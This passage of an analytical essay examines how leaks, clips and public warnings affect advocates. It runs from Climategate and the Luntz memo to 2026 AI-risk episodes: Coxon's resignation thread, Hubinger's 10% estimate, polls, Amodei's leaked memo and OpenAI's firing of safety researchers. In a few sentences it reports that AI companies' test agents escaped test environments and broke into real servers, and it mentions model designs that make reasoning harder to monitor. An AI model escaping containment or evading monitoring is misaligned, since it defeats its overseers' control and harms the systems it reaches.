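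However, the comparison covers more than a year, during which much else happened. The Pew Research Center asked a similar question in October 2009, a month before the emails leaked, and found that belief had dropped from 71% to 57% since April 2008. Most of the fall in belief may therefore have come before the leak. The Pew figures do not measure trust in scientists.

Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists* reports a June 2010 survey that asked about the emails directly. About a third of Americans remembered hearing or reading about them, but 71% of those people could recall no details, so only roughly one American in ten knew anything specific. Only 9% said the episode showed that climate scientists should not be trusted. The survey also asked about a real mistake in a published United Nations report, about how soon Himalayan glaciers would melt, and 13% said such reports should not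 be trusted. The questions differ, but the error in a public document seems to have reduced trust at least as much as the stolen emails did.

Jon Krosnick, a Stanford survey researcher, thought scientists were overreacting. His latest survey at that point dated from 2009, so his comments in Big Think's *Data Show That Climategate Has Had Limited Impact on Public Perceptions* relied partly on 30 years' experience of how slowly American opinion changes. He suspected some people had doubts because recent weather had seemed cooler.

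In the working paper, the loss of trust was mainly among political conservatives and people with a strongly individualistic worldview, who tend to dislike government interference. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming. An average can hide this kind of damage, because if a tenth of the public loses trust, the effect on policy is very different when that tenth is spread evenly than when it makes up a large part of one party.

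The emails also affected people who pass on scientific information. Maibach (2011) found that the emails had undermined belief in global warming among American television weather presenters, and possibly their trust in climate scientists. Most American adults watch local television news, and most regard weather presenters as a trusted source on global warming. If a leak makes a journalist who covers AI more sceptical, that could matter more than its effect on thousands of readers who forget the story in a month, though advocates who worry about leaks tend to think of the public or politicians.

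### When the messaging advice leaks

In the early 2000s the Republican pollster Frank Luntz wrote a memo about how to talk about science, whereas the scientists' emails were mostly about the science itself. The Environmental Working Group, a campaigning organisation in Washington, obtained the memo. All Our Yesterdays' *Republicans urged to question the scientific consensus* dates the exposure to 4 March 2003.

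Much of the advice was ordinary. Extracts in CorpWatch's *Memo Exposes Bush's New Greenwash Strategy* show Luntz recommending "climate change" over "global warming" and "conservationist" over "environmentalist", because voters associated environmentalists with extremism. An advocate who chooses between "dignity" and "jobs" is making the same kind of choice, and a leak of the advice on wording alone would have been mildly embarrassing.

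Luntz's advice was damaging because it contradicted his own view of the scientific debate. He told Republicans that the debate was "closing [against us] but not yet closed", and then advised them to make the lack of scientific certainty "a primary issue". Readers could see that he expected the claim to become untenable and wanted politicians to use it while they could, which would be damaging in any context.

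In 2012 documents leaked from the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes climate science, and the institute called one of them a fake. Common Dreams (2012) noted that the emphasis on uncertainty was very much in line with the Luntz memo. An authentic leak can make a later document of doubtful origin easier to believe, even when the two come from different organisations on the same side.

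### Two group chats from 2025

Group chats have since become a common source of leaks, and two leaked in different ways in 2025. In March, The Atlantic's editor, Jeffrey Goldberg, revealed that the US national security adviser, Michael Waltz, had accidentally added him to a Signal chat where senior officials were discussing air strikes in Yemen. Goldberg at first withheld the operational details. After officials denied that the chat had contained war plans, the magazine published the messages, two days after its first story. The leak also revealed that Vice President JD Vance had privately questioned the timing of the strikes. Waltz left his post about five weeks later.

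In October, Politico published extracts from about 2,900 pages of messages between leaders of Young Republican groups, including many racist or antisemitic jokes. The members had carried on even though one of them wrote that they would be "cooked" if the chat ever leaked. Several lost jobs or positions within days. In both cases, employers and party officials punished individuals quickly, without needing to wait for an election. Few people who warn about AI answer to voters, but most have employers who could respond in the same way.

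### The leaks nobody remembers

These episodes are a biased sample because they are all ones that people remember. Clinton, for example, had already used the baskets image in August 2016 at closed fundraisers in California, where she divided Trump's voters into everyday Republicans and "the deplorables". Someone who attended told a reporter, who published it, but almost nothing happened even though her words had reached a hostile audience.

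KPBS attributes the difference to wording, because Clinton had not yet said "half" in the earlier remark. That is plausible, but the later remark was also quoted exactly, drew laughter from the audience and was heard by a group of campaign reporters at once. Two cases are not enough to tell which of these differences mattered. There would also have been little reason to look for the earlier remark if the later one had not become famous.

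Judging from famous cases can lead people to greatly overestimate the harm a leak does. Suppose 50 remarks leak. Five become national stories and do their speakers 100 units of harm each, while the other 45 do 2 units each. The average leak then does 11.8 units of harm. Someone who remembers only the famous five will estimate 100, and will set the highest acceptable leak probability at less than an eighth of what it should be. These numbers are invented, but the same method will overestimate the harm whenever a few leaks are disastrous and many are forgotten.

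The probability that a remark will leak is even harder to estimate, because that requires counting the remarks that never leaked. Clinton held more than 320 closed fundraisers in that campaign, and outsiders don't know how many remarks made there would have caused trouble if they had leaked.

The bias does make the "47 percent" result more convincing. The video is famous because so many people thought it was devastating. If it moved only about 2% of voters for 16 days, a typical leak about a presidential candidate probably moves fewer.

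Some missing cases would point the other way. An official who reads a leaked message and stops returning the sender's calls will not appear in any poll or news archive, and may never tell the sender why. Losing a contact this way matters more to an advocate who depends on a dozen officials than to a candidate who needs 60 million votes.

Researchers could reduce the problem by starting with a complete archive instead of a famous quotation. The climate scientists' emails are one such archive. It contains more than 1,000 messages, but only a handful of phrases became notorious. Independent raters could mark every sentence that looks damaging out of context, then check how many appeared in the press. The result would still apply only to people whose correspondence someone had a reason to steal.

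## Public posts, interviews and podcasts about AI risk

The AI warning that drew the most attention in September 2026 was public from the start. On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large amount of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

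Coxon's thread ran to seven posts. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the one that spread furthest in the press, in which he said the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but expressed fear in private. He complained that the companies' safety work could not stand up to the pressure to compete, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call the safety work fake.

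Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic. He replied the same night that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one.

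Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that without better alignment, humans would permanently lose control of superintelligence and that most people could then die.

These posts were all public, and neither Coxon nor Hubinger had written one version for colleagues and another for everyone else. The case therefore shows context collision, the unintended merging of audiences, rather than the exposure of a tailored message. "Unintended" describes Hubinger's case better than Coxon's. According to paddo's (2026) blog post about the affair, *I Agree With Jacob*, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, so he had clearly planned for a large audience. Hubinger's reply reads like a remark to other researchers, though anyone replying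 to a resignation thread on X should expect strangers to read it.

### How far the posts travelled

Two researchers had resigned earlier with similar warnings. Lichtenberg (2026) compares their reach with Coxon's in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, and paddo gives later figures for Coxon.

| Author | Company left | Date | Views | Reposts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million | not given |
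| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million | about 5,000 in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | over 100 million within days, 169 million by 13 September | 164,000 by 13 September |

Some news reports treated the number of views as the number of people reached. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, wrote that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but one person can view a post several times. Growth in views also slowed quickly. The total was about 115 million on 9 September, so roughly two thirds of the views recorded by 13 September came within the first day.

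Coxon's post drew about one repost for every 1,000 views, a lower rate than Sharma's, which drew about one for every 200. The comparison is rough because a post's first readers are mostly followers, who share more readily than strangers do. It still suggests that the difference in reach came less from how readers responded than from how many people saw each post through X's recommendation system, news coverage or prominent accounts.

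According to paddo, this warning spread when the others didn't because colleagues confirmed it. A resignation is one person's claim, but when the head of alignment science endorses it and adds a number, readers learn something about the company. Lichtenberg gives more weight to timing. When Leike resigned, few Americans had an opinion about data centres. By September 2026, 64% told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems.

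Lichtenberg's other explanation is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. This can happen with a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence of whether he was right.

These explanations are hard to separate because everything changed at once, but the July open letter counts against paddo's account. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI. That was far more corroboration than Coxon got, yet Lichtenberg ranks the letter among the warnings with less effect. This may be because it was about policy and gave no odds of anybody dying.

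### What a 10% chance means to different readers

Hubinger's figure was ordinary for AI researchers, who use "p(doom)" as shorthand for a person's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists estimates of 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

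These researchers use the number to express a degree of belief, since there are no past cases of civilisations building superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency. Someone who says 10% may mean that they can't rule the outcome out and would be surprised, but not astonished, if it happened. Two colleagues can say 5% and 20% and still think they broadly agree.

Most people encounter small probabilities of death in safety records, which are based on counts of past failures. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, which would stop anyone from boarding. People who hear Hubinger this way take him to be reporting a known defect in a product that his company was still selling.

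The warning also changed as people repeated it. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* summarised it as a researcher saying his company believes AI "could kill all humans" within a decade. Hubinger had written "we", so there was some basis for mentioning the company. But the summary leaves out the 10% and the word "personally", so a reader could easily mistake an unlikely outcome for an official forecast.

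paddo's summary also changed the time frame. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade and Hubinger about the next decade, which most naturally means the ten years to 2036, but the merged version has Hubinger putting extinction at over 10% "this decade". If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 1% a year and only about 4.4% by the end of 2030, less than half the figure in the summary. Hubinger never said the risk was constant, though, and a researcher who expects rapid progress might put most of it early.

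The reply is alarming with or without the missing words, because the person responsible for preventing everyone's death sincerely believes there is a 10% chance of it. Outsiders missed the uncertainty around the estimate but understood its main point, so Stanciuc was right to say that the clip was not taken out of context.

### A gaffe, a sales pitch or a successful warning

Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a communications gaffe or deliberate "fear marketing". The two charges are hard to reconcile, because a gaffe hurts the company and marketing helps it. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and The Information expected the posts to complicate the sale. VandeHei and Allen describe critics who thought Anthropic and OpenAI were exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract rules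 that would favour large companies.

Coxon had tried to preempt the marketing charge by writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in his thread. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, so he kept a financial interest in the industry. But he also suggested in the thread a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would be unlikely to raise the value of an AI company.

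In October, Alexander replied to the idea of a corporate plot, addressing the companies' warnings in general. He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, citing the survey and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who turned to activism in 2023. Company leaders had also given the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence. Alexander also thought such a plot would be remarkably stupid.

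The 2013 transcript is good evidence that Amodei's belief is sincere, because there was no company valuation for him to protect at the time. The plot theory requires the leaders to be lying, and Alexander's evidence counts heavily against that. The transcript doesn't show whether Amodei's company now benefits from his belief. Nor does it refute the weaker complaint that sincere warnings can also be commercially useful, since a person can sincerely fear a product, sell it, and notice that talk of its power impresses customers.

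On the other reading, the posts succeeded where earlier warnings had failed. Lichtenberg found that no earlier resignation or letter had produced so quick a response from both sides of politics. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

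As paddo noted, getting senators' attention is not the same as passing a law, and Sanders had already been drafting his bill. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had left the public anxious without telling people what to do. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected from the left that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres, AI weapons and the executives getting rich. An advocate who wants progressive allies should take Lennard's objection seriously, because it concerns which harms get discussed and would still apply if Hubinger's estimate were correct.

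Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, rejected the Anthropic researcher's warning at an industry conference on 10 September. He said it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop", and that fears about jobs, data centres and extinction had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) also reports that he thinks free markets, industry cooperation and work with the government could limit the harm.

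Michael's reaction is weak evidence of how much the posts harmed Anthropic, because the department and Anthropic were already in court. Talks over the military's use of Claude had broken down earlier in the year, and the department had declared Anthropic a threat to the US supply chain. By September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere. Michael was already hostile to Anthropic before Coxon posted the thread, which he then mentioned in a speech.

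### What polls found before and after

Long before Coxon resigned, many Americans said they feared extinction from AI. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in which 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

The fear did not seem to affect their politics much. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended three months before the posts. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Almost everyone who expected extinction ranked something else higher.

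The gap between 53% and 27% is also a reason to be careful when comparing polls. The surveys were seven months apart and covered different populations, but neither difference seems large enough to halve the share of people who hold a belief, so question wording probably explains much of the gap. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared eight days after the thread. Its figure is ten points higher than Yahoo's, which could easily be because the question was different.

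The best comparison comes from a question that the Quinnipiac University Poll asked twice. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the reverse. Both figures had changed little since March. The question concerns daily life, so the answers could miss a rise in fear of extinction, but the results show no sign that the posts turned people against AI in general.

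Quinnipiac also found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own, although the thread had mostly been about the danger from AI agents. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped.

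According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In the 18–21 September survey reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

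Three years is too long a gap to attribute the change to one thread, and liberals may have grown worried well before September. But the figures weaken the idea that the warning crossed party lines. Although it reached Ted Cruz, conservatives as a group were no more concerned than in 2023. Conservatives may now associate the subject with liberals, which makes a badly received message to them more damaging for advocates.

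The effect on trust is the hardest to judge. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Without an earlier figure from the same question, nobody can tell whether Hubinger's candour raised or lowered that percentage.

### Old posts, careers and donations

Critics of AI warnings also look into the speakers' backgrounds, and they were scrutinizing Coxon's within days. Axios reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and paddo notes that some critics said six weeks. Either is a short time for someone presented as an insider, and he worked on pretraining, not safety. This weakens his authority on Anthropic in particular, but it doesn't affect the reply from Hubinger, whose job is safety.

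The most elaborate attempt came from the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, argued that effective altruists had planned a campaign for a government-imposed AI slowdown and had used Coxon's resignation, the July letter and an escape by OpenAI's test agents to promote it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and its donors have long funded work on AI risk.

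The July letter acknowledged organisational support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, and Wang used public records to look into the people behind them. He found that Page Hedley of Guidelight had an account on the movement's online forum dating from 2015, a talk at its 2016 conference, and a LinkedIn entry for a job at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from a fund set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

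For Hedley's colleague Steven Adler, the evidence was a donation to a political committee. Most of the committee's money came from a group called Public First, which got most of its own money from Anthropic.

Each item may be accurate, but the article does not support its title. FTX collapsed in November 2022, so Bankman-Fried's money reached Longview more than a year before Hedley's listed job there. The three links between Adler and Anthropic show only that he and the company gave to the same cause. The records do show that people who organised the letter knew one another and belonged to the same movement. That is useful to know, but most open letters come about this way, and this one named its organisers.

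The same career can also support the opposite conclusion. Alexander, writing two weeks before the Stanford Review article, quotes a New Yorker report that in 2017 Hedley, then OpenAI's policy adviser, gave executives a presentation on avoiding an arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI companies. Wang thinks Hedley's long involvement suggests premeditation, while Alexander thinks it suggests that people were worried about this when there was little to gain from it. The biography is consistent with both readings, because either a sincere person or a schemer could have attended that conference.

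Alexander's essay answers the general charge of a corporate plot and, given its date, can't be a reply to Wang. paddo had already responded to one part of the accusation, the coordinated timing of Coxon's thread, by calling it an ordinary press embargo. He also observed in mid-September that nobody had answered claims about who funded safety fellowships. Leaving such claims unanswered is probably a mistake when the answer is dull, because publishing a plain list of donors early would leave an investigator less to discover.

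Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) draws on old writing about subjects other than AI risk. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who advised an OpenAI programme on public participation in AI rules. In 2021 he had suggested alternatives to banning or fully restoring Donald Trump's Facebook account, including posting delays and expert review. The article presents these suggestions as a model of political censorship and treats Ovadya as a link between policing speech and governing AI. It also mentions that the head of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has argued for open borders.

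Both positions matter to the article's readers because they identify the speaker as a political opponent, though neither is relevant to whether an AI model is dangerous. An advocate can prepare a careful message about AI for conservatives, and a critic can answer it with the advocate's old opinions on immigration. In this way, boyd's point about searchability applies to everything a person has published, including what they wrote for people who had never heard of AI risk.

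### Public warnings as evidence in court

Plaintiffs in two 2026 lawsuits used AI leaders' public statements against their companies. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. The subscribers alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits cited the leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

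When a chief executive says "this is dangerous and we should all slow down", the subscribers can use the statement in their suit as evidence of collusion if the companies slow down, and the nonprofits can use it in theirs as evidence of recklessness if they don't. A company lawyer might reasonably prefer silence, which would widen the gap Coxon complained about between what executives say to the press and what they say in private.

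American courts generally let one side use the other's own words as evidence, but the quoted side can insist that the court hear the rest of the passage. People quoted on X have no such right, so a speaker whose full statement is better than the extract may do better in front of a judge than in front of the public.

### Why long conversations produce clips

Coxon wrote each of his posts and could decide how it would read on its own. But a podcast guest may talk for three hours, and then someone else chooses the half-minute that most people will hear.

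At 150 words a minute, a three-hour conversation contains about 27,000 words, and a one-minute clip holds about 0.6% of them. Suppose each minute has a 0.5% chance of including a remark that a critic could use. The formula used earlier for a room of listeners then gives about a 5% chance of at least one such remark in a ten-minute television interview and about a 59% chance in a three-hour podcast. The 0.5% is invented, and the true rate surely depends on the guest. It probably also rises during the recording, as the guest relaxes.

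Long podcast interviews encourage guests to speak as if only the host were listening, and the host often already agrees with them. Guests try out thought experiments, accept the host's phrasing to keep the conversation moving, and joke about extinction as people in the field do. They also tend to define a term only once, so a guest who explains in the fifth minute that "doom" includes several outcomes short of extinction probably won't repeat it in the 140th. A critic can then search an automatic transcript for "extinction" without listening to the interview.

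Hosts cut many clips themselves to advertise the episode. After Coxon appeared on the Fox News programme Special Report, the show's account posted his answer that AI was possibly the most dangerous technology people had ever created, under the words "ULTIMATE SUPER WEAPON". The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, embedded the post in a commentary against what it called AI hysteria and described his call for regulation as a "pitch". The clip matched what Coxon believed, and the Daily Wire could use it against him without editing it.

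Fans also cut clips, and some clippers do it for money. In 2022 The Observer described how members of an online course run by the influencer Andrew Tate flooded TikTok with clips of him, and could earn commission when viewers signed up. Other clippers are paid a set rate per thousand views, which gives them an incentive to pick the guest's most startling sentence and end the clip before the qualification, even if they don't dislike the guest.

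Nobody seems to have measured how long clips about AI risk usually run, but the platforms' limits give a rough idea. YouTube capped its short videos at one minute until October 2024, when it raised the cap to three. At 150 words a minute, three minutes is only 450 words, which may be enough for a claim and its main qualification but not for the argument behind it.

### Short versions and full passages

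There are few well-documented cases of AI risk podcasts being clipped in ways that misrepresent what the speaker meant. The closest examples come from a television interview, a newspaper interview and a conference talk.

| Speaker and occasion | Short version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, CNN, September 2026 | "I agree with Jacob" | "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" |
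| Geoffrey Hinton, The New York Times, May 2023 | He left Google to criticise it | He left to discuss AI's dangers without weighing the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly |
| Geoffrey Hinton, conference talk, 2016 | People should stop training radiologists now | The same, because AI would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten |

The title of paddo's post quotes only the first half of Amodei's sentence, though the post quotes it in full further down. This matters because Amodei and Coxon disagreed about what to do. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models. Amodei had written in an essay published the day before the interview that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Someone who saw only the title might think that Anthropic's chief executive had endorsed the call for a ban.

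Hinton himself corrected the impression about Google in a post on the day the article came out. This was easy because he had one simple fact to add and people wanted to hear from him that day. A less famous researcher might have reached only a few hundred followers with the same correction.

The meaning of Hinton's radiology remark changes less when it is read in context. Critics of his warnings still repeat it because hospitals went on hiring radiologists. The short version omits his allowance that it might take ten years, but the clip is fair, since he did say that people should stop training radiologists, and he meant it. He was wrong, at least about the timing, and later told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of reading scans.

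Coxon's Axios interview shows how easily someone could make a misleading clip. He said "The word doom is kind of silly", which on its own sounds as though he had changed his mind, but he went on to say that serious industry leaders were on record as expecting the potential for human extinction. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. This appears to contradict his post that neither company was acting responsibly, much like the invented "Pick one" example. He explained that companies under pressure to race will have to cut corners later, but a critic could quote both statements accurately and leave out that explanation.

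Long recordings can also protect a speaker. Alexander's defence of Amodei relies partly on a July 2017 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, from when Amodei was an ordinary OpenAI employee with no company to promote. Amodei told the host that he worked mainly on safety, worried about an arms race between AI developers, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. The episode was still online nine years later, and Alexander could quote whole passages from it.

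## Private briefings, internal memos and group chats about AI

Coxon complained that AI executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. Outsiders can check this against leaked messages, but someone had a reason to leak each one, so they are hardly typical of what executives write. The two best-known leaked messages from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew attention for his comments to staff about money and rivals rather than human extinction.

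### Two messages to Anthropic's staff

WIRED reported a July 2025 Slack message in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. According to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*, he acknowledged that the money would enrich "dictators", which he called "a real downside". He added that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was, unfortunately, a difficult principle to run a business on.

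Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, contrasted Amodei's leaked message with Anthropic's earlier opposition to funding from authoritarian regimes. The message contradicted the public position, but in it Amodei was openly explaining a change of policy to people who would remember the old one. Outsiders would have noticed the change anyway once a Gulf fund invested. Because of the leak, critics learned of it sooner, and they also learned that Amodei had admitted their main objection was right.

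The second message did more damage. Talks between Anthropic and the Defense Department had failed because the company would not let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February 2026, President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's systems, the department declared the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. Amodei sent the message to his staff within hours.

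The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that the memo was 1,600 words long and went to more than 2,000 employees. The Information had the memo five days later. If each reader had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on, the listener formula would make a leak about 86% likely.

*Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", its staff "gullible", its supporters "Twitter morons" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies". He also accused Altman of "dictator-style praise to Trump". Fortune (2026) also quotes the word "mendacious". These phrases total 13 words, less than 1% of the memo. According to The Decoder, Amodei had written "80% safety theater", which allows that some of the safeguards were real, but the outlet's own headline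 dropped the percentage.

On 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised "for the tone of the post". He said the post was out of date and did not reflect his "careful or considered views", and that Anthropic had not leaked it. He did not withdraw any particular claim, so readers couldn't tell whether he still thought Altman had lied.

The memo was blunter on policy than Anthropic's public statements but consistent with them, since the company had openly objected to the same two military uses. The clearest difference was in how Amodei described relations with the government. He told staff that the administration was punishing Anthropic for a lack of political loyalty, but wrote in the apology that the company had "much more in common with the Department of War than we have differences". Both can be true, but an official who had read the memo would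 probably discount the apology.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026) reported that the memo had jeopardized negotiations, and Peers, in *Anthropic CEO’s Candid Comments Imperil Chances of a Compromise*, took the same view. Amodei was still trying to reach a settlement when the memo leaked. Soon after the apology, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, denied that any negotiation was under way. But the department had announced the designation before the leak, and its letter confirming this reached Anthropic on the day the story broke. The memo therefore can't have caused the dispute, and nobody can show that it decided the outcome.

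The damage among Anthropic's supporters is easier to see. Nolan describes a backlash from several people who had broadly sided with the company. Critics pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's limits on military use. OpenAI later admitted that its deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and added restrictions, so a politer version of Amodei's criticism might have won over some of the people he insulted.

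### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Companies that have had leaks, or fear them, also police what employees tell outsiders. After OpenAI's test agents escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate.

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information.

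A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. In it, they deny being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Researchers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and some designs would make that reasoning harder to read. The three say that they don't know who leaked the story and that it undermined their work to get AI companies to agree on limits for such designs.

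That argument about motive is reasonable, but the people making it have an obvious interest in the answer, and it doesn't establish who the source was. OpenAI publicly accused them of mishandling information, not of giving it to reporters.

All three also described what the company had told them. Korbak said a manager told him, without giving details or putting it in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed.

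Jasmine Wang's case concerned an executive's inbox, which she had used for recruiting. The letter says that she asked the IT department to remove her access and that it didn't. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons, and did not link the dismissals to METR. OpenAI told NPR, for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the mishandling went beyond the work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". METR declined to comment.

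These accounts may be compatible. The three say OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, so an employee could have spoken to METR in good faith and still broken a rule that managers considered clear. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing which rules and messages OpenAI meant.

The letter also says that former colleagues are now "afraid to speak" and that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". This is testimony from three people who had just lost their jobs rather than a survey of those who stayed. But cautious employees who can't tell which conversations are allowed will plausibly avoid permitted ones too. OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers for alleged leaking in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it was unclear what information the two had leaked.

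OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader told staff "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" and strongly agreed with the recommendations the three had made. OpenAI may have written the memo with reporters in mind, so it is weak evidence of what the company's leaders say when they expect no outsider to read it.

### A private journal in court

In 2017 Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, kept a journal for himself. It had no other readers who could leak it, but a lawsuit made parts of it public more than eight years later. Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued the company, Brockman and Sam Altman, alleging that they had betrayed its charitable mission. His lawyers obtained the journal through discovery, which requires each side to hand over relevant documents. Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming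 US trial against Musk*, reported that passages appeared in newly unsealed court documents.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints the passages Musk quoted next to longer extracts from the same notes. The longer extracts don't always favour OpenAI.

When Musk's lawyers shortened one quotation, they presented him as opposing a change to OpenAI that he had been proposing. According to their filing, Musk had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". The notes of the call show him asking how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and which would also be some kind of corporation.

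In another, more ambiguous passage, Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they set up a for-profit company three months later, "it was a lie". Musk's lawyers presented this as anxiety about hiding a plan. In the longer extract, Brockman goes on to draft a more careful statement about their fundraising concerns, so he may have been trying to avoid a promise he might break.

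A third passage looks worse when quoted in full. Brockman predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit. The filing's quotation ended there, but Brockman's sentence continued "just without him". A few lines earlier he had written "the true answer is that we want him out".

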